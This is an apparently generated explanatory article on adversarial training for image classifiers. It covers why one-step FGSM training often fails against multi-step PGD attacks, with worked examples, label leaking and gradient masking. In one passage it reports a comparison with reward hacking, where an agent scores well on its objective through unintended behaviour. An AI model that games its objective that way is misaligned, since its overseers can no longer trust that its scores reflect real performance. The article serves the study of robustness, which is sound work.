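# Adversarial training with one-step FGSM perturbations and why it often fails against multi-step PGD attacks

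## One-step and multi-step attacks, and training against them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although a person still sees what was there before. In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, 2014) shifted the pixel values of a panda photograph by about the smallest amount that an 8-bit image can record. GoogLeNet, a strong image classifier of the time, confidently labelled the result a gibbon.

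Adversarial training is among the most trusted defences. The developer attacks the training images and trains the network to label the attacked versions correctly. Because the attack runs on every batch, the compute it needs largely determines whether the defence is practical. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, while projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small ones and needs several times as much compute. Since 2016 researchers have known that a network trained on a one-step attack can resist one-step attacks very well and still fail badly against multi-step ones. They have also found settings in which one-step training works, so the small amount of compute the attack uses does not fully explain the failures.

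### The budget and the score

Any claim about robustness must limit how much the attacker can change the input, because an attacker with no limit could replace the panda image with a photograph of a real gibbon. The input is a vector x of d numbers. For an image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, d is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, each coordinate of which must lie between −ε and ε, where ε is the perturbation budget. This constraint is written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. The permitted inputs fill a box centred on x with sides of length 2ε, called an ℓ∞ ball.

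Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, so researchers write ε as a fraction of 255, or drop the denominator and write "ε = 8". The common choice for CIFAR-10 is 8/255. *Fast Is Better than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) reports results at 2/255 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of full-size photographs.

Goodfellow and colleagues justified very small budgets by noting that an 8-bit image discards everything below 1/255 of the range, so a sensible classifier should not react to finer changes. That argument does not cover a budget of 8/255, which is an imperfect proxy for "looks the same to a person". In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people CIFAR-10 images that AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, had perturbed within 8/255. From this small study, they estimated that about a tenth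 of such images no longer fit their original label. Perfect robustness at that budget is therefore not a reasonable target. This problem affects the comparison between FGSM and PGD less, since both attacks search the same set of allowed perturbations.

Attackers also differ in what they know. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines a white-box attacker as one with complete access to the model, including its parameters, and a black-box attacker as one who sees only its outputs. A black-box attacker can still attack the model by building adversarial examples on a different model and using them against the target.

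Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a specified attack at a specified perturbation budget, and it depends heavily on the attack. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a CIFAR-10 network against PGD at 8/255. It classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, 56.1% under white-box FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. Because an attack can miss errors that a stronger one would find, each robust accuracy is an upper bound on the network's accuracy against the best possible attack.

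### The objective that both kinds of training approximate

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a single optimisation problem. With θ for the network's weights, y for the true label and L for the loss (the quantity that ordinary training reduces), the problem is

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the permitted perturbation that most raises the loss for one input and fixed weights. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the weights to make this worst-case loss small on average. If the inner maximum is small enough for some input, no perturbation in the box fools the network on that input, whatever method the attacker uses.

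Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a realistic network because, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, computing the optimal adversarial example is NP-hard. Adversarial training therefore relies on approximations such as FGSM, which is crude, and PGD, which is better.

Mądry and colleagues appeal to Danskin's theorem, which shows that to reduce a maximum, it suffices to find the point where it occurs and follow the ordinary gradient of the loss there, treating the point as fixed. This is why adversarial training can replace each image with its attacked version and train as usual. The theorem assumes a continuously differentiable loss and a true maximiser. Practical training has neither, because common network components put kinks in the loss and attacks find only approximate maximisers. Mądry and colleagues still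 observed that training against PGD steadily reduced the adversarial loss. With a bad maximiser, though, the weight update lowers the loss at some point in the box, and the theorem gives no reason to expect the maximum to fall too.

### One step: FGSM

FGSM replaces the loss inside the box with its tangent at x. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, so that gᵢ tells how fast the loss rises when coordinate i increases. Then

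L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_d δ_d.

The budget restricts each δᵢ separately, so one can maximise the sum term by term. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = ε; if gᵢ is negative, it is δᵢ = −ε. Either way the term contributes ε|gᵢ|. Hence

δ = ε · sign(g),

and the predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of all the |gᵢ|. For the tangent this is the exact maximum, with nothing left to gain from further search.

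FGSM uses the sign of the gradient because the limit ε applies to each coordinate separately. Changing one coordinate doesn't reduce how much the attacker can change another, so every coordinate with a non-zero slope should change by the full ε, however small the slope. (With a limit on the Euclidean length of δ, the best perturbation would instead be proportional to g itself.) The per-coordinate limit also explains why invisible changes can have a large effect. On a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255, the predicted rise in loss is 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96, times the average absolute value of a gradient coordinate. Goodfellow and colleagues made essentially this argument for linear models, where the largest change to any pixel stays at ε while the combined effect grows with the number of pixels.

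### Many steps: PGD

The tangent is reliable near x and may be worthless at the far corner of the box. The natural remedy is to take a short step, compute the gradient afresh, and repeat. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, used such a scheme under the name of basic iterative method, moving each pixel by 1/255 per step. PGD, as the term is now used, adds a random starting point:

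δ⁰ = a uniform random point in the box,
δᵗ⁺¹ = clip( δᵗ + α · sign(gradient of L at x + δᵗ), −ε, ε ).

α is the step size, and the clipping moves any coordinate outside the permitted range back to the nearest edge. Implementations also keep the perturbed pixels within the valid range of an image. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network with 7 steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. The steps add up to 14/255, so a search starting from the original image can reach the edge of the permitted range and still have steps left to change direction.

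PGD-n is PGD with n steps. An evaluator can also run the attack several times from different random starting points and count an image as broken if any run succeeds. For example, PGD-50-10 uses 50 steps and 10 restarts. FGSM and PGD are both what Chan (2020), in *Lecture 35 Max-loss attack and regularized attack*, calls max-loss attacks. They increase the loss within a fixed perturbation budget, whereas a min-distance attack looks for the smallest change that alters the label.

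Put inside a training loop, the two attacks give the following procedures, with η for the learning rate. First, one-step training in its plain form:

```
for each epoch:
    for each batch (x, y):
        g = gradient of L(θ, x, y) with respect to x
        δ = ε · sign(g)
        θ = θ − η · gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to θ
```

And multi-step training:

```
for each epoch:
    for each batch (x, y):
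        δ = random point in [−ε, ε], drawn anew for each coordinate
        repeat n times:
            g = gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to x
            δ = clip(δ + α · sign(g), −ε, ε)
        θ = θ − η · gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to θ
```

The second loop becomes the first when n = 1, α = ε and δ starts at 0. Both loops train only on attacked images, whereas older recipes also included clean ones. Goodfellow and colleagues weighted the losses on clean and FGSM inputs equally, and Kurakin and colleagues attacked 16 of the 32 images in each batch.

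### What a training step costs

Each gradient requires a forward pass and a backward pass. Ordinary training needs one such pair per batch. One-step training needs two, one for the attack and one for the weights, and training with PGD-n needs n + 1. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) and *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) both count this way. The extra computation occurs only during training, since the finished network still classifies an image in a single forward pass.

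The count slightly exaggerates the difference. Bartoldson and colleagues note that a backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes when it computes gradients for the weights, but only about as much as one when it computes gradients for the image alone. A training update is then equivalent to 3 forward passes and each attack step to 2, so an update with n attack steps totals 2n + 3. The table compares both counts with ratios of the training times that Shafahi and colleagues report for CIFAR-10 and its 100-class counterpart, CIFAR-100.

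| Training | Gradient computations per batch | Cost in forward passes | Ratio to ordinary training, by forward passes | Ratio of reported times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| FGSM | 2 | 5 | 1.7 | – |
| PGD-2 | 3 | 7 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| PGD-7 | 8 | 17 | 5.7 | 6.4 to 6.9 |
| PGD-10 | 11 | 23 | 7.7 | – |

The reported times fall between the two counts, which is good agreement for wall-clock measurements. Shafahi and colleagues report that training took 780 minutes for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 5,418 minutes, nearly four days, for one trained with PGD-7. For ImageNet, they cite two earlier groups that used 53 and 128 high-end graphics processors. One-step training in less than twice the ordinary time would let laboratories without such clusters train robust networks. It would also let a researcher try several ideas in the time that multi-step training takes for one.

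### A case where one step is enough

A classifier with three input coordinates, weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and no bias answers +1 when the score w · x is positive and −1 otherwise. The input is x = (0.5, 0.8, 0.2), its true label is +1, and the perturbation budget is ε = 0.1. The clean score is 1.0 − 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.3, so the classifier is right. Its logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−score)), is 0.554.

The loss falls as the score rises, so its gradient points in the opposite direction to w and has signs (−, +, −). FGSM moves to x + δ = (0.4, 0.9, 0.1). The new score is 0.8 − 0.9 + 0.05 = −0.05, so the classifier wrongly predicts −1, and the loss is 0.718. PGD with steps of 0.025 from the centre of the box proceeds as follows.

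| Steps taken | δ | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0.3 | 0.554 |
| 1 | (−0.025, 0.025, −0.025) | 0.2125 | 0.593 |
| 2 | (−0.05, 0.05, −0.05) | 0.125 | 0.633 |
| 3 | (−0.075, 0.075, −0.075) | 0.0375 | 0.675 |
| 4 | (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | −0.05 | 0.718 |
| 5 or more | (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | −0.05 | 0.718 |

PGD takes four steps to reach the corner that FGSM reached in one, and clipping then undoes every further move. A random start changes the route and the number of steps but leads to the same corner. A randomly chosen corner is unlikely to work, because only this one of the box's eight corners brings the score below zero, and the next lowest score is 0.05. Random noise is a poor attack for the same reason, since its effects on the score through different coordinates mostly cancel.

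For any classifier of this form, with label y equal to +1 or −1 and bias b, the highest loss in the box is log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w · x + b))), where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. In the example, ‖w‖₁ is 3.5, so the exponent is 0.35 − 0.3 = 0.05 and the loss is again 0.718. Goodfellow and colleagues describe FGSM on logistic regression as exact. Training on FGSM examples therefore solves the min-max problem with its true inner maximum, and robust accuracy under FGSM equals robust accuracy under PGD run to convergence.

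What does the work here is slightly weaker than linearity. The logistic loss is itself a curve, and its gradient shrinks or grows as the input moves. But no coordinate of the gradient ever changes sign within the box. Whenever that holds, for any model at all, the loss rises steadily along each coordinate towards the FGSM corner, which must then be the worst point in the box. PGD can beat FGSM only if some gradient coordinate changes sign inside the budget, and for that the loss has to bend. (A linear model with more than two classes can already fail this test, since its most threatening rival class may change on the way to the corner.)

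An example with a single coordinate shows how curvature in the loss can make FGSM fail. Suppose that moving the coordinate by δ changes the loss by δ − 12δ², again with ε = 0.1. The slope at zero is positive, so FGSM moves to δ = 0.1, where the change is 0.1 − 0.12 = −0.02, and the loss is lower than on the clean input. PGD with steps of 0.025 moves to 0.025 and then to 0.05, where the slope is negative, so it steps back. It then alternates between these two points, where the loss is 0.0175 and 0.02 above its clean value, close to the maximum of about 0.021. Training on the FGSM point would do little to reduce the loss at the points PGD finds.

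### When one attack predicts another

Real networks fall between these two toy examples, partly depending on the budget ε. The linear approximation's error comes from the next term in the Taylor expansion, ½ δᵀHδ, where H holds the second derivatives of the loss. Doubling ε doubles the rise that FGSM predicts and quadruples this error term. Standard networks are piecewise linear, so applying this second-derivative argument to them needs some care, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion confirmed that the linear approximation is better for shorter perturbations there too. Mądry and colleagues also observed that at small ε the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to find perturbations close to those PGD finds.

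Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure this local linearity by gradient alignment, which is the cosine of the angle between the gradient at x and the gradient at a random point in the box around x, averaged over inputs. A model that is linear throughout the box scores 1, and one whose gradients are nearly unrelated from point to point scores about 0. In their CIFAR-10 run with FGSM training at 8/255, the average PGD loss never exceeded the average FGSM loss by more than 5% for roughly the first 22 epochs. The model then suffered the sudden breakdown known as catastrophic overfitting. So FGSM can be a nearly perfect attack on a deep network at the usual budget and then stop being one later in the same training run.

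For any network produced by one-step training, we therefore have to ask when its robust accuracy under FGSM predicts its robust accuracy under PGD at the same ε. The budget must match because a larger ε would lower the score regardless of the number of steps. The prediction is exact for the two-class linear model. For the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, it is about ten points too high (56.1% against 45.8%) but still informative. One-step training makes prediction harder because it optimises performance under FGSM, which is also the predictor. Training can lower the loss at the FGSM corner by changing the weights so that the loss stays low throughout the box of allowed perturbations, as the developer hopes. It can also change them so that the gradient at x points to a harmless corner while harmful points remain elsewhere, which is a form of gradient masking. The training loss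 falls in both cases. FGSM checks only one of the 2³⁰⁷² corners (roughly 10⁹²⁵) of the box around a CIFAR-10 image.

The question is therefore whether robustness to the attack used in training transfers to a different attack on the same network. Much of the literature instead uses "transfer" to mean that an adversarial example built on one model also fools another. Many black-box attacks rely on this, and they can give very different results from white-box attacks on the same network. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 50.0% of PGD-7 examples built on the network itself (the white-box case), 64.2% of those built on an independently trained copy, and 86.0% of those built on a copy trained only on clean images, which is close to its accuracy with no attack.

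## Early success on one-step attacks and the first failure on iterative ones, 2014 to 2016

Goodfellow and colleagues derived FGSM from a theory of why adversarial examples exist. In 2014 they argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, while the usual explanations were extreme nonlinearity and overfitting. Engineers build networks from nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train, so small changes to an input should add up as they do in a linear model. If so, a single gradient gives an attacker nearly all the information needed, and a defender can generate training examples with little computation. Christian Szegedy's group had already trained on a mixture of clean and adversarial inputs, but each adversarial input required a computationally demanding constrained optimisation, which made extensive experiments difficult.

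### The MNIST result

Goodfellow and colleagues ran their main tests on MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits. They set ε to 0.25 of the pixel range, and people can still read the digits after a change of that size because the images are nearly black and white. FGSM made a maxout network (one whose units each output the largest of several linear functions) misclassify 89.4% of the test images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. When they trained the same kind of network on their equal mix of clean and FGSM losses, its error on FGSM examples fell to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, leaving the error at 86.2% when the noise moved every pixel by +ε or −ε. Adversarial training also reduced the error on clean digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network trained this way averaged 0.782% over five runs, compared with 1.14% for a network of that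 size without adversarial training.

Goodfellow and colleagues measured robustness in this experiment only with FGSM. Examples built on the original network caused 19.6% error on the adversarially trained one, slightly more than the 17.9% caused by examples built on the trained network itself. This looks odd in hindsight. An attacker with full access can also use examples built on another model, so a white-box attack that causes fewer errors than those examples has missed some. The gap was under two points, and researchers in 2014 had little reason to dwell on it.

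Later evidence counts against the theory behind FGSM, which assumes that the network is close to linear around the input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its FGSM version lie in different linear regions of the network, and that the network is markedly less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. FGSM can still be a good attack on such a network, because the number of regions doesn't measure how sharply the slope changes between them. But the finding means that one linear approximation can't be assumed to hold for every perturbation the attack is allowed to make.

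### A warning about measurement

In *DeepFool* (2015), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard were already testing FGSM-trained networks with an iterative attack, also called DeepFool, that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. It replaces the classifier with a linear approximation, steps to the nearest decision boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. They trained small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks for five more epochs on only perturbed images, made with either DeepFool or FGSM. Training on DeepFool examples increased the average distance to the boundary by about 50% on the MNIST networks and about 40% on one of the CIFAR-10 networks. Training on FGSM examples could reduce this distance, and it raised the same CIFAR-10 network's error on clean images from 11.5% to 21.2%.

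Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues blamed the size of the FGSM perturbations, which were much larger than necessary to change the label. To check this, they doubled and tripled DeepFool's perturbations and found that robustness fell as well. Their experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of taking one step from the effect of stepping too far. It also left out the half of the 2014 loss computed on clean examples. It did show that the measured change in robustness depends on the attack used to test it. When they tested an FGSM-trained network with FGSM, the gain looked larger than it did under DeepFool, and an initial drop in robustness did not show up at all.

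### The ImageNet experiment

Kurakin and colleagues applied adversarial training to ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, in 2016. They trained Inception v3, one of Google's image classifiers, on 50 machines for about 150,000 updates. After 10,000 updates on only clean images, they replaced half of each batch with attacked versions and gave each attacked image a weight of 0.3 relative to a clean one. A network trained at a single perturbation size ε became robust only at that ε, so they drew a new ε for every attacked image, between 0 and 16 on the 255-point scale, with small values more likely.

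The attack in their main experiment was a variant of FGSM that moves towards a wrong class instead of away from the right one. Let y_LL be the class to which the network currently assigns the lowest probability. The "least likely class" attack is

δ = −ε · sign(gradient of L(θ, x, y_LL) with respect to x).

The same three researchers had introduced this choice of target in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016). ImageNet has many closely related classes, so an attack that only raises the loss may turn one breed of sled dog into another. The least likely class is usually something quite different, such as an aeroplane.

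They also tested a version of this attack that takes the small steps of their basic iterative method. The number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, so an attack at ε = 8 took ten steps. The third attack was the basic iterative method itself, which pushes the prediction away from the true label. The table gives top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the network's top prediction is correct.

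| Attack | Training | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, least likely class | Ordinary | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| One step, least likely class | Adversarial | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterative, least likely class | Ordinary | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Iterative, least likely class | Adversarial | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Basic iterative | Ordinary | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
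| Basic iterative | Adversarial | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |

Against the one-step attack the training looks like a near-complete success. At ε = 8 accuracy rose from 27.2% to 74.5%, about three points short of the trained network's 77.6% on clean images, and the price was only 0.8 points of clean accuracy. Ten steps towards the same kind of target then cut the trained network to 3.0%, where the ordinary network scored 1.8%. Under the basic iterative attack the trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one, 23.5% against 26.4%. (Those scores are higher because the basic attack is the weaker search, so the 3.0% is the better estimate of what the network can withstand.)

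Even two or three steps, the number the formula allows at ε = 2, cut the adversarially trained network's accuracy from 73.5% under the one-step attack to 29.1%. The same change of attack lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by only seven or eight points, so adversarial training had widened the gap between the two attacks.

In the one-step rows, the trained network's accuracy rises from 73.5% at ε = 2 to 74.5% at ε = 8. Every perturbation allowed at the smaller budget is also allowed at the larger one, so accuracy under the best possible attack can only fall or stay level. The rise means that the one-step attack becomes less effective as its budget grows. The ordinary network's accuracy shows a similar rise between ε = 8 and ε = 16, so the attack is crude even against a network without adversarial training.

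Kurakin and colleagues tested whether larger networks would help. Models with twice the usual number of filters per layer were almost as accurate on one-step adversarial images as on clean ones, but no model came close to that on iterative ones. They also tried training on iterative examples, which took a lot of computation, lowered clean accuracy significantly and gave no robustness. They suggested that much larger models might be necessary. A year later, Mądry and colleagues made multi-step training work on smaller images, and *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) describes it as one of the most popular and effective methods.

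The 2016 figures come from one early method, tested with attacks that are weak by later standards. One-step training has since improved. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), the best one-step methods compared reach about 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. That isn't directly comparable to the 3.0% on ImageNet, because CIFAR-10 has only ten classes to ImageNet's thousand, but it does show that the ImageNet failure doesn't generalize to all one-step training.

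### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues avoided plain FGSM in their main experiment because a network trained and tested with it was more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. At ε = 8, the network classified 88.7% of FGSM images correctly but only 76.6% of clean images. They called this effect label leaking and defined it for individual images. A label has leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial image built with the true label but misclassifies a corresponding one built without it.

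The gradient formula shows how a label can get into the image. Write z_k for the network's raw score for class k and p_k for the probability it assigns to that class. For the usual cross-entropy loss, the input gradient is

g = p₁∇z₁ + p₂∇z₂ + … + p_K∇z_K − ∇z_y.

Only the last term depends on the true label y, so changing the label changes g and, in general, its pattern of plus and minus signs. FGSM adds this pattern to the image at full strength, and training rewards the network for answering y. The network's weights determine every ∇z_k, so training can make the patterns for different classes easy to tell apart. A network that has learned to recognise these patterns gets a low training loss on FGSM images without becoming robust to anything else.

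The least likely class, by contrast, depends only on the image and the weights, so a perturbation aimed at it can't add information about the true label beyond what the image already holds. Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested a second network this way, and its accuracy was lower on adversarial images than on clean ones, as usual, at 73.4% for ε = 8 against 77.3%. The effect also disappeared under iterative attacks, even those that use the true label. The formula doesn't guarantee this, since y still enters every step. They presumed that many small steps produce more varied and less predictable perturbations than a single large one, so the network has no simple pattern to learn.

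In an appendix, they compared networks trained on several one-step attacks. After 90,000 updates, they tested each network against ordinary FGSM at ε = 8. Accuracy was 37.9% without adversarial training and 85.3% with FGSM training. Aiming at the least likely class during training gave 76.2%, and a random class 76.5%. But training on FGSM with the network's top prediction in place of the true label gave only 40.9%, barely better than no adversarial training. Avoiding the true label is evidently not enough to make a one-step attack useful for training, even against other one-step attacks.

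They also went back to the MNIST network of 2014 and found that it leaked at most 79 labels in a test set of 10,000. That is less than one percentage point, so leaking does not explain the fall in FGSM error from 89.4% to 17.9%. Nobody had noticed the effect earlier because the errors that FGSM caused on MNIST far outnumbered the labels it leaked.

More direct evidence that networks can infer the label from the perturbation came later. In *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2023) assigned every CIFAR-10 image a random label, built the FGSM perturbation from that label, and checked whether the network would predict it. A network trained with FGSM at 16/255 predicted the random label more than 90% of the time, and one trained at 8/255 did so about 40% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Because the labels were random, the networks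 must have inferred them from the perturbations. Both networks had undergone catastrophic overfitting, which Kurakin and colleagues did not study, so the test shows that the mechanism exists but not how much of the 2016 effect it explains.

Part of the effect may have a different cause. In *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017) trained a 110-layer CIFAR-10 network on least-likely-class examples, whose perturbations don't use the true label. The network still classified 95.2% of FGSM images correctly at ε = 16, compared with 92.3% of clean ones. The test perturbations did use the true label, but the network couldn't have learned to recognize such perturbations during training. Its accuracy under an iterative attack at ε = 4 was 9.2%.

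Na and colleagues compared the gradient at the clean image with the gradient at points further along the FGSM direction. In their adversarially trained networks, the correlation became slightly negative at an ε between about 1 and 3. Beyond such a point, moving further in the original direction lowers the loss, as in the one-coordinate example where FGSM overshot the peak. They also found that FGSM images and least-likely-class images have similar gradients, which would explain why training on one attack protects against the other. On this account, a network can reach high accuracy on FGSM images without a hidden code for the label, as long as its loss rises briefly and then falls before the end of the step.

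The two explanations support different advice. If the true label is the problem, developers should choose an attack that doesn't use it, as Kurakin and colleagues recommended. *Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018) disputes this advice for training. In its experiments, FGSM did more damage than the least-likely-class and random-class variants, both to an ordinary network and to networks trained on any of the three, so its method trains on FGSM. If the loss surface is the problem, swapping one single-step attack for another won't fix it. The ImageNet table favours this second view, at least for robustness to iterative attacks, because the network that fell to 3.0% had trained without true labels.

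### The case for optimism

Kurakin and colleagues still thought one-step training was useful against black-box attackers who build their examples on a substitute model. To measure how often such examples transfer, they used 1,000 images, four ordinarily trained Inception networks and a budget of ε = 16. They kept the attacked images that fooled the source network and counted how many also fooled each of the others.

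FGSM examples transferred between 47% and 59% of the time, depending on the pair of networks. Examples from the basic iterative attack transferred 30% to 46% of the time. Those from the iterative least-likely-class attack transferred only 9% to 15% of the time, although they fooled their own source network more than 99% of the time. They suggested that iterative attacks overfit to the weights of the network they are built on. The iterative attacks that defeated the trained network were therefore less likely to transfer from a substitute network than the one-step attacks it resisted. They concluded that poor transfer gives indirect robustness against black-box attacks.

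However, all four networks in the measurement had ordinary training, so it did not show what would happen if the target or the substitute had gone through one-step adversarial training. Work in 2017 soon overturned the hope.

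## How a network can defeat the training attack without becoming robust, 2017

One-step training did not stop black-box attackers either. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) found that the adversarially trained ImageNet network of 2016 made more errors on one-step perturbations built on other networks than on those built on the network itself. Kurakin and Goodfellow, who had drawn the optimistic conclusion months earlier, co-wrote the paper. It attributes the result to a flaw in the training objective, since a network can reach a low loss by weakening the one-step attack used in training, with little gain in robustness.

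### Two kinds of minimum

The flaw is easiest to see if the notation shows what the FGSM perturbation depends on:

δ_F(θ) = ε · sign(gradient of L(θ, x, y) with respect to x).

Full adversarial training minimises the highest loss in the box. One-step training replaces that maximum with the loss at the FGSM point:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ L(θ, x + δ_F(θ), y) ].

The weights θ now appear twice in the objective. They determine the classifier, which training should improve, and the attack, which should stay as strong as possible, but nothing in the objective keeps the attack strong.

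For a sufficiently flexible network, Tramèr and colleagues argue, at least two very different kinds of weights minimise this objective. At the first kind of minimum the network is robust, so FGSM finds nothing because there is nothing to find:

L(θ*, x + δ_F(θ*), y) ≈ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ*, x + δ, y) ≈ 0.

The second kind they call degenerate. The tangent at x fits the loss so badly that FGSM lands far from the worst point:

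L(θ*, x + δ_F(θ*), y) ≪ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ*, x + δ, y).

The training loss, on the left of both conditions, can be equally low in the two cases. Only the maximum distinguishes the cases, and one-step training never computes it.

They compare this to reward hacking, where an agent scores well on its formal objective through behaviour its designer did not intend. Here the formal objective is a low loss on FGSM examples, and weights that make the linear approximation inaccurate achieve it without providing the intended robustness.

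Testing the perturbations on other networks can distinguish a degenerate minimum from ordinary overfitting. A network that had merely overfitted to FGSM perturbations would resist them, but the same perturbations would still fool other networks. At a degenerate minimum, the perturbations themselves are weak, so they should do less damage to any network.

The argument shows that bad solutions exist but does not show that training finds them. Training does not search for them directly, because each update treats δ as fixed and ignores how changing the weights would change the attack. It could still plausibly reach them. Each update lowers the loss at the corner the gradient pointed to, but no term in the objective controls the loss between the original input and that corner. If the loss stays high there, the loss surface curves in a way that makes a single large step fail. Measurements are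 needed to determine whether this happens in real networks.

### A curved example

Take a network's margin for the true class, meaning the true class's score minus that of its strongest rival. The network makes an error wherever the margin is negative. Suppose that along one direction the margin is

m(δ) = 1 − 6δ + 6δ²,

and that the budget is ε = 1. The slope at δ = 0 is −6, so the tangent predicts a margin of 1 − 6δ.

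| δ | Margin predicted by the tangent | True margin | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | correct |
| 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.125 | wrong |
| 0.5 | −2 | −0.5 | wrong |
| 0.75 | −3.5 | −0.125 | wrong |
| 1 | −5 | 1 | correct |

FGSM follows the slope to the edge of the budget at δ = 1. The tangent predicts a margin of −5 there, but the true margin is 1, the same as on the clean input, so the network answers correctly. The network is wrong everywhere between about δ = 0.21 and δ = 0.79, but FGSM skips this range. PGD, starting from the clean input with steps of 0.25, finds an error after one step and reaches the lowest margin after two, at δ = 0.5, where the slope is zero and the search stops.

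The logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−m)), is 0.313 at both the clean input and the FGSM point, but 0.974 at the PGD point. A developer who trained on the FGSM point would see a loss no higher than on clean data.

### Measurements on trained networks

Tramèr and colleagues first measured how much of the maximum possible loss the one-step attack reached, using the loss from an iterative attack as a stand-in for that maximum. At ε = 16/256, they tested the least-likely-class attack that Kurakin and colleagues had used to train the network. On 1,000 random test images, the one-step attack reached 19% of the iterative attack's loss on an ordinary Inception v3 and 7% on the adversarially trained one. On Inception ResNet v2, a larger architecture that they trained in the same way, the figures were 17% and 8%.

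The percentages are the one-step loss divided by the loss from a strong iterative attack, so a fall from 19% to 7% means the one-step attack became weaker relative to the iterative one. The paper's phrase "within 19% of the optimum loss" could suggest the opposite. However, an appendix on MNIST compares the FGSM loss with the iterative loss, and the highest ratio, 49%, belongs to a network that the paper describes as very close to linear. In the curved example, the ratio would be 0.313 / 0.974, or 32%. Since the iterative attack may miss the maximum loss, the ratios to the true maximum can only be the same or lower.

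The ratio is low even for the ordinary network, at 19%, so the one-step attack was a crude approximation before any adversarial training. But the ratio understates how well the attack causes errors. Once an image is misclassified, further steps can raise the loss many times over without adding an error. The one-step attack made the ordinary Inception v3 wrong on 69.6% of images.

A second measurement compared directions. If the loss were linear, one step and many steps would lead to the same corner of the box. The average cosine between the two perturbations was 0.13 for the ordinary Inception v3 and 0.02 for the adversarially trained one. If both attacks moved every coordinate by the full budget, a cosine of 0.13 would mean that they agreed on the direction for 56.5% of the coordinates, and 0.02 would mean 51%, barely more than coin tosses would give. (This cosine is not the same quantity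 as gradient alignment.)

The average gradient norm was larger in the adversarially trained network, at 0.17 against 0.10, so a flat loss does not explain why the one-step attack is weak. If training had made the loss nearly constant around each image, the gradient would be tiny and its signs would carry little information. Instead, the loss is steep near the image, but its slope leads the attack in the wrong direction.

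Tramèr and colleagues' plots of the loss for an adversarially trained MNIST network are consistent with this. The plots cover a plane defined by two directions, the network's own signed gradient and that of another network. The loss rises sharply along the network's own gradient very close to the image, but hardly changes in that direction over the full perturbation budget. Over the same budget, moving along the other network's gradient makes the network misclassify the image. This would also explain the 2016 finding that one-step attacks sometimes did more damage at smaller budgets.

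The MNIST perturbations are so harmless because the signed gradient often traces the outline of the digit. Adding it only dims the digit and leaves it readable. When the researchers replaced the whole image with the signed gradient, the adversarially trained network still classified the digit correctly 43% of the time.

These networks exhibit gradient masking, meaning that their gradients no longer lead an attack to errors that still exist. The term arose from other defences, such as defensive distillation and saturating networks, which make the gradient computation numerically unstable but leave the decision boundaries mostly unchanged. Wiyatno and colleagues accordingly define masking as what defence mechanisms do to prevent a model from revealing useful gradients. In one-step training, the masking results from the optimisation rather than from a mechanism built by a developer.

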